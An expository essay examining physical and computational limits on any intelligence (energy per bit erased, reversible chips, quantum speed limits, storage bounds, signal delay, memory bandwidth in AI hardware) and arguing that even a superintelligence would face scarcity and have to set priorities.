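# Physical and computational limits on any intelligence, and why a superintelligence would still have to choose

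## What it means for an intelligence to have limits

Any thinking system, living or artificial, runs on matter and energy, gets information through senses or instruments, and needs time to act. Physicists, computer scientists and economists have studied how much such a system could compute, learn and do, however good its design. Their results bear on the claim that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) would make setting priorities unnecessary because it could do everything worth doing without delay.

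The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that it was "hard to think of any problem" that a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve, including disease, poverty and environmental destruction. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that robots would one day outnumber people and provide so much that "you won't be able to even think of something to ask the robot for". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote more guardedly in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". Though none of them quite says so, their claims suggest that priorities would disappear if supply caught up with everything anyone wants.

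A few months later, Altman himself gave a reason for doubt. In a post called *Abundant Intelligence*, he suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor. If computing ran short, he wrote, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize", and since nobody wants to make that choice, his answer was to build more. More building might well make room for both projects. But the AI in this example is already intelligent enough for either one, and would have to choose only because both need the same limited supply of computing.

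### Intelligence and superintelligence

Definitions of intelligence based on human tests do not apply well to machines, whose senses, speed and memory can be quite unlike ours. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out to find a definition that would fit any kind of system. They also reviewed some seventy existing definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). In most of these, intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, is tied to success at some goal, and depends on adapting to different goals and surroundings. In Legg and Hutter's own definition, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

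They also gave it a mathematical form. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate, V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, and K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simple environments count for more: each extra digit in the program halves the weight. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run.

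The formula does not count the energy, memory or computing that an agent uses to think. Some rival definitions do include limited resources, but Legg and Hutter replied that the addition is "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if the world limits every agent anyway. It is wrong if some discovery could remove those limits, since it would be odd to deny that the immensely powerful machines that followed were intelligent. The definition therefore measures results and treats resources as part of the agent's situation. The newsletter Noahpinion quotes a different view, in which intelligence is a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that it measures how much an agent gets out of what it has, up to the most its inputs allow.

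Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper that Google DeepMind published in June, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts at virtually everything people do or care about. It uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system about as capable as the median person on most intellectual tasks. AlphaGo beats every human at the board game Go but does not qualify as ASI because it can do nothing else. A collective of millions of copies of one AI might qualify.

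One benchmark for a superintelligence is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group, and would perhaps work ten times faster or more. At ten times the speed, it would do hundreds of thousands of years of expert labour in one year, which is an enormous but finite amount of work.

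### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues state that such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they sort its limits into six kinds.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | How fast a signal can travel, how little energy computing can take, how fast a computer can run, and how much information fits into a given space with a given energy |
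| Real time | Experiments on weather, organisms, economies or societies, which run at the world's own pace wherever a simulation would be too inexact; large simulations take time too |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone could build with finite space and energy, and how quickly |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | How well an agent with incomplete knowledge and imprecise instruments can predict and control events |
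| Complexity theory | Problems for which the number of steps outgrows any computer as the problem gets larger |
| Logic | Questions that no program can answer, and truths that a given set of axioms cannot prove |

The paper includes the caveat that it is hard to judge from these limits alone whether any particular feat is possible, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. To compare a feat with a limit on energy or computing, we need to know the least energy or computing the feat requires, and nobody knows that for curing ageing. Many bounds in complexity theory also describe the worst case, and approximate methods often do well with far less computing than the worst case would need. The six limits neither refute nor support Musk's claim in Davos that ageing is "a very solvable problem".

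### Three distinctions

A resource is anything an agent uses up or occupies when it acts: energy, computing, memory, laboratory capacity, materials, and time. An engine uses up its fuel, while a patient occupies a hospital scanner, and nobody else can use it until the scan is over.

A resource is finite if there is a limited amount of it, whether or not anyone wants more. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) argues that every agent that could physically exist has finite memory, processes information at a finite rate, and receives it through a channel of finite capacity. An agent without these bounds would need infinite energy and infinite size. These claims seem safe. A resource is scarce when there is too little of it to serve every use that the agent values, so one use excludes another. The earth's atmosphere is finite, at roughly five million billion tonnes, yet one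 person's breathing does not limit another's. If the same two people were trapped in a disabled submarine, air would be scarce, although they would need no more of it than before. Scarcity depends on wants as well as amounts, so physics alone cannot establish that a resource is scarce.

It also matters whether effort can move a limit, because people who confuse the two kinds will misjudge what AI can become. A hard limit is a bound set by physics or mathematics that no skill or investment can shift. A radio message to Mars takes at least three minutes, however good the transmitter. A bottleneck is the input that currently holds back the whole result, and effort may relieve it. A restaurant with six cooks and one oven can buy a second oven, though it may then find it is short of waiters. In the talk quoted above, Musk named electrical power as the limiting factor for AI. He said that chip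 output was growing exponentially while electricity supply grew by at most 4 per cent a year, so manufacturers would soon make more chips than anyone could switch on. This is a bottleneck, because new sources of power, such as the solar panels he went on to discuss, could relieve it. Genewein and colleagues list other bottlenecks, including a shortage of good training data, the rising cost of chips and energy, and deliberate slowdown by governments. They suggest something that might counter each one, and leave open which could stop progress for years and which would only slow it.

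A system can also do less by a given date than it could do eventually. A keen reader can get through a shelf of novels in a few years, but if she has only until Friday, she can finish one and must choose which. Genewein and colleagues estimate, on assumptions they call conservative, that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Someone who can wait a decade may run it with little thought about the cost, but someone who needs the answer this year must decide whether it is worth $1 billion. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei's essay on the good that powerful AI could do, accordingly treats how fast the advances come, and which come first, as the key question.

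### Scarcity and opportunity cost

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the economist Lionel Robbins (1932) explained when limits force a choice, using the case of a man alone who divides his day between work and leisure. Robbins concluded that the man has to choose because he wants both, has too little time to get all he wants of each, and can spend any given hour on either.

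If any of these conditions is missing, there is no need to choose. Someone who wants two things and has ample time and means for both has no decision to make. Nor does someone whose scarce resource has only one use. Robbins's example was the manna in the Bible, which may have been scarce, but which nobody could economise if they could neither trade it nor save it for later. Saving matters here because using a thing today and using it tomorrow count as alternative uses. In the second edition, of 1935, Robbins added a further condition, that the ends differ in importance. Without that difference, the chooser cannot rank the ends and is like the donkey in the fable, stuck halfway between two equally attractive bundles of hay.

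Robbins based his definition of economics on these conditions. He called it the study of behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". According to Howson (2004), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, this is often credited as still the most widely used definition of the subject. Robbins wrote about human behaviour, but his conditions apply to anything that has several goals and too few resources to pursue them all. The conditions do not require deliberation. Robbins remarked that the solitary man's conduct has the form of a choice whether or not he thinks about it. Similarly, a computing centre that runs jobs in order of arrival has a system of priorities, even if nobody there ever discussed one. Prioritisation in this sense means settling which uses of a resource come first and which the agent delays, reduces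 or gives up.

Robbins also thought it conceivable that creatures might exist with no need to choose, because their ends were so few that every good was free to them, as air usually is to us. In Musk's forecast, the need disappears because the supply of goods grows until it meets people's wants.

The opportunity cost of using a resource in one way is the value of the best alternative given up. Suppose three teams want an electron microscope for the same night, and their projects are worth 10, 7 and 4 on some common scale. Giving the night to the first team has an opportunity cost of 7, not 11, because only one of the other teams could have had the microscope. If nobody else wanted it that night, the opportunity cost would be zero.

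A choice can mean giving up a lot even when no money is spent. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an organisation could multiply its artificial researchers by twenty in weeks if it had to install new hardware, or in hours if it gave those researchers priority over its other computing work. In the second case, the organisation gives up whatever its existing machines would otherwise have done.

### Units

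Information is measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Each further bit doubles the number of possibilities one can tell apart, so twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of about a million.

The joule is a unit of energy, and the watt is a rate of using it, equal to one joule per second. A gigawatt is a billion watts. Altman puts the average ChatGPT query in 2025 at 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,200 joules, which an oven uses in a little over a second. Ten gigawatts for one hour would power about 29 billion such queries. The United States uses 500 gigawatts on average, by Musk's figure, so the ten gigawatts in Altman's example are a fiftieth of that.

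Computing work is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in floating-point form, a format that lets computers handle very large and very small numbers. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, takes about two billion FLOP. FLOP measure an amount of work, as joules do, and FLOP per second measure a computer's speed.

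Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from more investment and 3 times from better algorithms, then round the result, 11.25, down to 10. Ten more years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion. All three factors are uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty.

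## The energy that computing costs

Some of the growth in effective compute comes from chips that do more arithmetic per joule of electricity, but chips that work the way today's do can't keep improving this way forever. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat, and that the minimum amount depends only on the temperature. Ordinary computers erase information all the time, so this minimum limits how much they can do with a joule, no matter who designs them.

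### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Any object with two stable states can store one bit, if we label the states 0 and 1. Erasing the bit means putting the object into a standard state, say 1, whatever state it was in before.

Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements a thing could be in. If a memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, that uncertainty adds k ln 2 to its entropy. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. After the erasure the memory certainly holds 1, and the k ln 2 is gone. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory lost. Surroundings at absolute temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they take in heat Q, which means that

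Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The right-hand side is Landauer's limit. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it is roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Computers erase information even when nobody deletes a file. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits in a chip, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the gate keeps no record of which. An operation like this, whose input can't always be worked out from its output, is called logically irreversible.

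The limit also prevents any intelligence, however clever, from gaining usable energy just by sorting molecules. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a tiny door to let the fast ones collect on one side and the slow ones on the other. The resulting temperature difference could drive an engine. But the demon has to remember what it saw, and to keep going it must eventually clear its memory, which creates at least as much entropy as the sorting removed.

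Physicists and philosophers questioned Landauer's principle for decades, and no one could test it directly until it became possible to measure the heat from a single particle. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, used a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in water. A laser that switched rapidly between two spots held the bead near one or the other, so its position stored a bit. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the spots, pushed the bead towards the right-hand one, and raised the barrier again. They filmed the bead, calculated the heat from its movements, and typically averaged over more than 600 cycles. When each cycle lasted long enough, the average heat levelled off at Landauer's limit, kT ln 2. Single runs sometimes released less because water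 molecules happened to push the bead in the intended direction, but the average did not go below the limit. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe the result in more detail. An experiment on one bead cannot prove that the limit applies to every possible device. The argument for that rests on the second law of thermodynamics, which does not depend on what the memory is made of.

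Faster erasure released more heat. For long cycles, Bérut and colleagues found that the average followed

Q = kT ln 2 + B/τ,

where τ is the time spent pushing the bead and B is a positive constant. If the push takes half as long, the excess over the limit doubles. Sloppy erasure, on the other hand, is cheaper. If the bead ends up on the correct side with probability r, the minimum falls to kT[ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]. A procedure that works nine times out of ten could release as little as 0.37 kT, about half the full price. At r = 0.5 the minimum is zero, since a procedure that leaves the bit to chance has erased nothing.

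### How far chips are from the limit

To turn a limit on erasures into a limit on arithmetic, we need to know how many bits a FLOP erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) made a rough estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it loses 8 bits. They added a little for intermediate steps and rounded to 10. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, that gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips at the time performed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which is lower than the ceiling by a factor of three million, or some 6.5 orders of magnitude.

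The chips of 2026 have not changed this picture much. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips performs up to 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, or twice as many 4-bit ones. That is 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, which looks no better than the earlier figure but includes the power used by the whole site. Ostrovsky reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips themselves. If that holds here, the chips alone perform at least twice as many operations per joule.

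Only about two of the 6.5 orders of magnitude are within reach of CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all of today's processors, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The paper starts from Landauer's limit and adds what a working chip needs. A transistor that only just met the limit would lose its bit to thermal noise, and making it reliable takes ten to a hundred times more energy. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers switches at least 30 transistors and perhaps 3,000. Each switch also has to charge a wire, which in many chips already uses more energy than the transistor does.

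Ho and colleagues combined these costs, using a wide range for each, and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They gave a 50% chance that progress would stop before chips became 207 times as efficient as NVIDIA's H100, then the leading AI chip. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation).

Moving data also takes a lot of energy. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, fetching one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, more than thirty times as much as a 16-bit arithmetic operation and over a billion times Landauer's limit. In 2012 Bérut and colleagues cited predictions that silicon circuits, then about a thousand times above the limit, would reach it within a couple of decades, which now looks very unlikely.

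The table shows how many 8-bit operations a one-gigawatt site could perform at each level of efficiency. I converted only the units and the precision. For precision, I used Ho and colleagues' rule that halving the number of bits cuts the energy per operation to a quarter. The last column gives the time needed for 10^26 FLOP, roughly Ostrovsky's figure for training a leading language model.

| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | One gigawatt, FLOP per second | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
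|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 2026 site | 7 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^21 | 4 hours |
| Ceiling for present chip technology (Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 85 seconds |
| Landauer ceiling (Davidson and colleagues) | 3 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^28 | 3 milliseconds |

These are peak speeds, which real training runs don't reach. The figures in the lower two rows also hold only if all the power reaches the chips.

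Progress towards either ceiling takes time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives two rates for the improvement in leading chips' energy efficiency: roughly 40 per cent a year, and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is nearer 30 per cent a year. At those rates, a 200-fold gain would take 16 to 21 years and a three-million-fold gain 44 to 58. Some past gains came from using shorter numbers, which Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink further. Smaller transistors have brought slower gains. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021. Improvement of 40 per cent a year would have made it more than five times as efficient.

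Better designs may make up some of the difference, and AI can now produce them. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) presents a general-purpose processor that the company's AI systems designed from the instruction set to the final layout. The processor achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core on 25 test workloads. But general-purpose processors use much of their energy on control circuitry, and AI chips have already cut much of that, so the same approach may save less energy there.

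Since Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, another way to reduce the energy a computer needs is to cool it. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory that flips a bit at −269°C (about 4 kelvin) using an estimated five times the limit. But refrigeration uses up much of the energy saved. The limit at 4 kelvin is about 75 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin up to 300. Including that joule, the total energy needed is back at the room-temperature limit. Cooling can bring a real machine closer to the limit, but lowering the limit itself requires colder surroundings to absorb the computer's heat.

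### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasure, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle go below it. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, loses information, as an AND gate does. But if the gate also passes one of its inputs through unchanged, no information is lost, and applying the same operation again restores the original pair.

In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed that any computation can be done in reversible steps. The machine runs the computation forwards, keeping every intermediate result, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the computation backwards, which returns all the working memory to its starting state without erasing anything. After a calculation of a billion steps with a thousand-bit answer, only those thousand bits would need erasing.

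The method roughly doubles the number of steps, and the intermediate results can take up an enormous amount of memory. A machine can save memory by keeping only some of these results and recomputing the rest, which takes even more steps.

Reversible logic is also not enough by itself, because moving charge quickly releases heat whether or not any information is lost, so the voltages have to rise and fall gradually. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Hannah Earley, who co-founded the reversible-computing company Vaire, calculated precisely how the heat falls as such a computer slows down. In an example she gave FirstPrinciples, a chip at half the clock speed needs a quarter of the power, so two of them can do the work of one full-speed chip on half the power. By the same reasoning, ten chips at a tenth of the speed would together need a tenth of the power. This suits AI, where many chips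 can work on parts of a calculation at once, but it requires more hardware. The energy savings are also limited, because real transistors leak a little current all the time, and slower operations leave more time for leakage.

Errors set a further limit. Thermal noise will sometimes flip a bit, and to correct the error, the computer has to identify which bit flipped. This leaves a record that it must eventually erase. If one operation in a million goes wrong at random, the record needs at least 0.00002 bits per operation on average. That is tiny next to the 10 erasures per FLOP in the Forethought estimate, but a noisier machine would have to erase more.

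Reversible hardware is at a very early stage. Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, has a resonator that passes energy back and forth to the circuits, much as a pendulum keeps its energy between swings. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder circuit, where anything above 1 means a net saving. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* gives a consistent figure, about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip uses for the same computation. Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, that the team had kept the logic simple to concentrate on the resonator. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's silicon as proof of concept.

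Michael Frank, who studied reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories before joining Vaire, estimated that it might eventually make computing up to 4,000 times more energy-efficient, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025). A 30 per cent energy saving on an adder shows that the principle works in silicon, but it is weak evidence that gains in the thousands are possible.

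### Measuring intelligence in bits per joule

FLOP per joule measures how efficiently a machine does arithmetic, but a machine can do a lot of arithmetic without achieving anything useful. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence leaves out energy. Two proposals from 2026 try to relate energy to something closer to intelligence than arithmetic.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, suggest one measure for learning and another for control. The learning measure is the number of bits an agent newly stores about the structure of its environment, divided by the energy it used. Suppose a robot starts in a maze chosen at random from 1,024, with no idea which one it is in. If it learns exactly which maze it is in, it has gained 10 bits, and if that took five joules, it scores 2 bits per joule. The control measure counts the distinguishable outcomes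 the agent can reliably bring about within a given time, converts that count to bits, and divides by the energy used. A heater that can hold a room at any of eight temperatures has 3 bits of control before dividing by energy.

For the learning measure, Takahashi and Hayashi derive an upper bound of 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule of heat, the reciprocal of Landauer's limit, or about 3.5 × 10^20 at room temperature. The bound holds for an agent that reuses its memory, because it must overwrite old information to store new information. An agent with an unlimited supply of blank memory could copy information into it reversibly and release arbitrarily little heat, though copying with almost no heat would be extremely slow. Preparing blank memory also takes energy, so leaving that energy out makes the agent look more efficient than it is.

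One test of the method compared two language models from the same family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. On a standard test of word prediction, the larger model needed 2.98 bits to encode each token (a word or part of a word) and the smaller one 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the larger model needs about 4.5 × 10^8 fewer bits. Training it took about 4.4 × 10^9 more joules, so each extra joule saved roughly 0.1 bits.

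The apparent gap of more than 21 orders of magnitude between AI and the bound means very little, because it depends on the number of tokens chosen. With ten billion tokens instead of one billion, the same two models would score 1 bit per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that such numbers are relative to the benchmark and make sense only for comparing systems under the same rules. They also attribute the diminishing returns from larger training runs to algorithms and engineering, since current systems are far from the thermodynamic limit.

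*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work an agent does per unit of information it processes irreversibly. An agent scores highly if it uses a few well-chosen bits to set off a large and useful chain of events. Fagan generalises Landauer's bound to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum, but someone must still specify which work counts towards the goal.

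Both proposals offer ways to measure efficiency, not a maximum for intelligence, and they differ on what an intelligent system should be efficient at. For an agent with limited energy, the more useful result is Takahashi and Hayashi's rough budget for repeated operation. The bits the agent learns plus the bits of control it exerts cannot exceed about Q/(kT ln 2), where Q is the heat it releases. They present this budget as a yardstick that depends on simplifying assumptions. Where it holds, even an agent working exactly at Landauer's limit would have to divide a fixed amount of heat between learning and acting.

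### What else a joule could do

If chips reached the Landauer ceiling, the energy for today's level of AI use would cost almost nothing. Ostrovsky puts AI's power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts worldwide. With chips three million times as efficient, the same computing would need something like ten kilowatts, about as much as ten microwave ovens.

So far, however, total energy consumption has kept rising because, Epoch AI reports, companies install new chips faster than engineers make them more efficient. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. Electricity is still a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 priced at $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. But as hardware gets cheaper, energy will make up more of the cost of each computation, and operators who cannot get a grid connection are short of power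 no matter how much they would pay.

More efficient chips also wouldn't change the tradeoff between training a model and using it. By Ostrovsky's figures, training a leading model takes about 10^26 FLOP and answering a prompt about 10^14, so one training run uses as much computing as a trillion answers. Chips at the Landauer ceiling would cut the energy needed for both by a factor of three million, so a training run would still use as much energy as a trillion answers. Better software could change that ratio by reducing the number of operations one of the two jobs needs. But as long as energy is scarce, an operator still has to decide which job gets the power.

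## Speed, memory and distance

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. A machine that erases nothing can avoid the heat required by Landauer's limit. But to work fast, it still needs energy available while it computes, though it may recover that energy afterwards.

### Energy and speed

For a bit to flip, something physical has to pass into a new state that a measurement could reliably tell from the old one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that this takes a minimum time. A system with average energy E, counted from the lowest energy it can have, needs at least

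t = h/4E,

where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 4E/h elementary operations per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule.

*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives the proof in a few lines. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies E_n, whose weights p_n add up to 1. Each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The new state is perfectly distinguishable from the old one only when Σ p_n cos(2πE_n t/h) and Σ p_n sin(2πE_n t/h) are both zero. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). If x = 2πE_n t/h, averaging both sides with the weights p_n makes the cosine and sine terms zero and leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, where E is the average energy. So t must be at least h/4E.

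Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar ceiling in the 1960s. Textbooks usually give it as E/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram of matter, which is a quarter of the later figure. According to Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus-Levitin proof doesn't depend on that reading, and *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) still treats the result as fundamental.

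Adding processors does not raise the limit. If a designer splits the energy among a thousand gates, each runs at a thousandth of the speed, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

### Information in a region

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a mass M this is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits per kilogram per metre of radius. The limit exists because quantum uncertainty blurs positions and speeds, so a bounded region with bounded energy has only so many states that anyone could tell apart. By the calculations of Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a hydrogen atom could hold at most four million bits and a proton 44.

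Most objects can store far less information than the Bekenstein limit allows. The limit for a one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre is 1.6 × 10^42 bits, but Lloyd's more detailed estimate of the maximum for the same mass and volume is 2 × 10^31 bits. A black hole does reach the limit, but a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about five million gigabytes.

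### Lloyd's laptop

Lloyd asked what these limits would allow a computer of one kilogram and one litre, roughly the size of a laptop. A kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, by E = mc². If all of that energy went into computing, the machine could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Lloyd calculated the memory by counting the states available to that much energy in a litre. The number of states is greatest when the matter has turned into radiation, which would have a temperature of about 600 million kelvin. The radiation could register 2 × 10^31 bits. Lloyd compares the memory to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". It would contain as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb, and the machine would have to control every part of it exactly.

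The laptop would also have to get rid of its errors. Even if its surface radiated erroneous bits away as fast as physics allows, it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. At that error rate, it would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun.

Lloyd says we may never reach these limits. They rule out faster computers but don't show that a computer close to the limits can work. Some small quantum computers already flip their bits in the minimum time for the energy involved, but they are slow because that energy is tiny. Nearly all the rest of their energy stays in the mass of their atoms.

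Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is a better guide to what someone might build. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and could change 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. According to Sandberg, much faster switching would take more energy than chemical bonds can withstand, and the material would begin to break up. Even at this speed, the computer would require control over every nucleus, and reading just 10^23 bits of its memory one after another, at a trillion bits per second, would take more than 3,000 years.

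### Size against unity

In the time light takes to cross Lloyd's laptop, each of its bits could flip about ten billion times. So even in a machine ten centimetres wide, information from one side can be billions of flips out of date by the time it reaches the other. This lag, measured in flips, grows as a computer gets larger or faster.

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, or about 3 centimetres between steps at ten gigahertz. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) concludes that a mind that wanted to be both quick and coherent would stay small. A signal following the Earth's surface takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side. A one-gigahertz processor completes 67 million cycles in that time.

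Sandberg measures the problem with a ratio,

S = length/(signal speed × cycle time),

which gives the number of cycles a part goes through while it waits for a signal from the other end. For the human brain, Sandberg takes a length of 0.1 metres, nerve signals at 100 metres per second and a cycle of a millisecond, so S is about 1. A later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, has neurons firing at most 100 times a second and delays of up to 100 milliseconds, which would raise the ratio to 10. For a data centre 200 metres across, with one-gigahertz chips and optical fibre, it is about 1,000.

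A large mind can stay unified by thinking more slowly. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so a mind that thought at our speed could be about 30,000 kilometres across, more than twice the width of the Earth, before light delay limited it. The table applies the same reasoning to faster minds, assuming that a mind at human speed takes a tenth of a second to act as a whole.

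| Speed relative to a human | Time for one act of the whole mind | Greatest width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 30,000 kilometres |
| 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 3 kilometres |
| 1 million | 0.1 microseconds | 30 metres |
| 1 billion | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 centimetres |

The other way is to let the parts work on their own. People can react quickly even though the brain as a whole is slow, because local systems handle most perception and movement, and the slower, higher levels are involved only when needed. Sandberg suggests that a much larger mind could have more of these levels, with the highest ones very slow, and might still experience itself as a single mind.

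One of Sandberg's designs, called Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres across, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its parts switch in a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Light travels only 0.3 millimetres in that time, so a unit can be no wider than that if its parts are to stay in step. A message between distant units takes about 40 billion cycles to arrive.

Most of Zeus is wiring. Its units form an outer layer 1,350 metres thick, and the links between them take up 2,200 times as much room as the units do, even though each unit has about a hundred links and only one in a hundred is long. A larger version would devote an even greater share of its volume to wiring. Doubling the radius makes room for eight times as many units, but the long links also double in length, so they need sixteen times the volume.

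Zeus can also use very little power. To stay at 4 kelvin, it can give off only about ten gigawatts, the same power as in Altman's example of choosing between cancer research and tutoring. Sandberg's second design, Uranos, is a swarm of separate machines that orbit a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun and run on its light. By Sandberg's figures, Uranos could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus. But a message between two of its distant machines takes 11 minutes on average, compared with a few hundredths of a second inside Zeus. A civilisation with enough material for only one of them would have to choose between more computing and quicker agreement among the parts.

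### Memory and links in today's AI

Present AI systems already spend much of their time waiting for data. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce the next one, the chips must fetch the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Memory therefore limits this stage more than arithmetic does, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). From 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

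By Ma and Patterson's figures, a 2026 chip with eight of the largest memory stacks could hold about 550 gigabytes and read about 16,000 gigabytes per second. Reading the whole memory once would take 34 milliseconds. If a model filled that memory and had to read all of it for each token, it could generate no more than 30 tokens per second, no matter how fast the chip did arithmetic.

Engineers can get more output from each pass by processing many users' requests together, since the parameters are then read only once for all of them. This doesn't speed up any single train of thought. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the amount read but requires more memory, and so often more chips.

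Splitting a model across chips lets them read its weights in parallel, but then they have to exchange results. *MCCL* (2026), which describes software for training models on networked Macs, estimates how long these exchanges would take. A 32-layer model with each layer split across the chips needs two exchanges per layer for every token. At 0.59 milliseconds each, the 64 exchanges would take 38 milliseconds, so the model could generate at most 26 tokens per second even if its arithmetic took no time.

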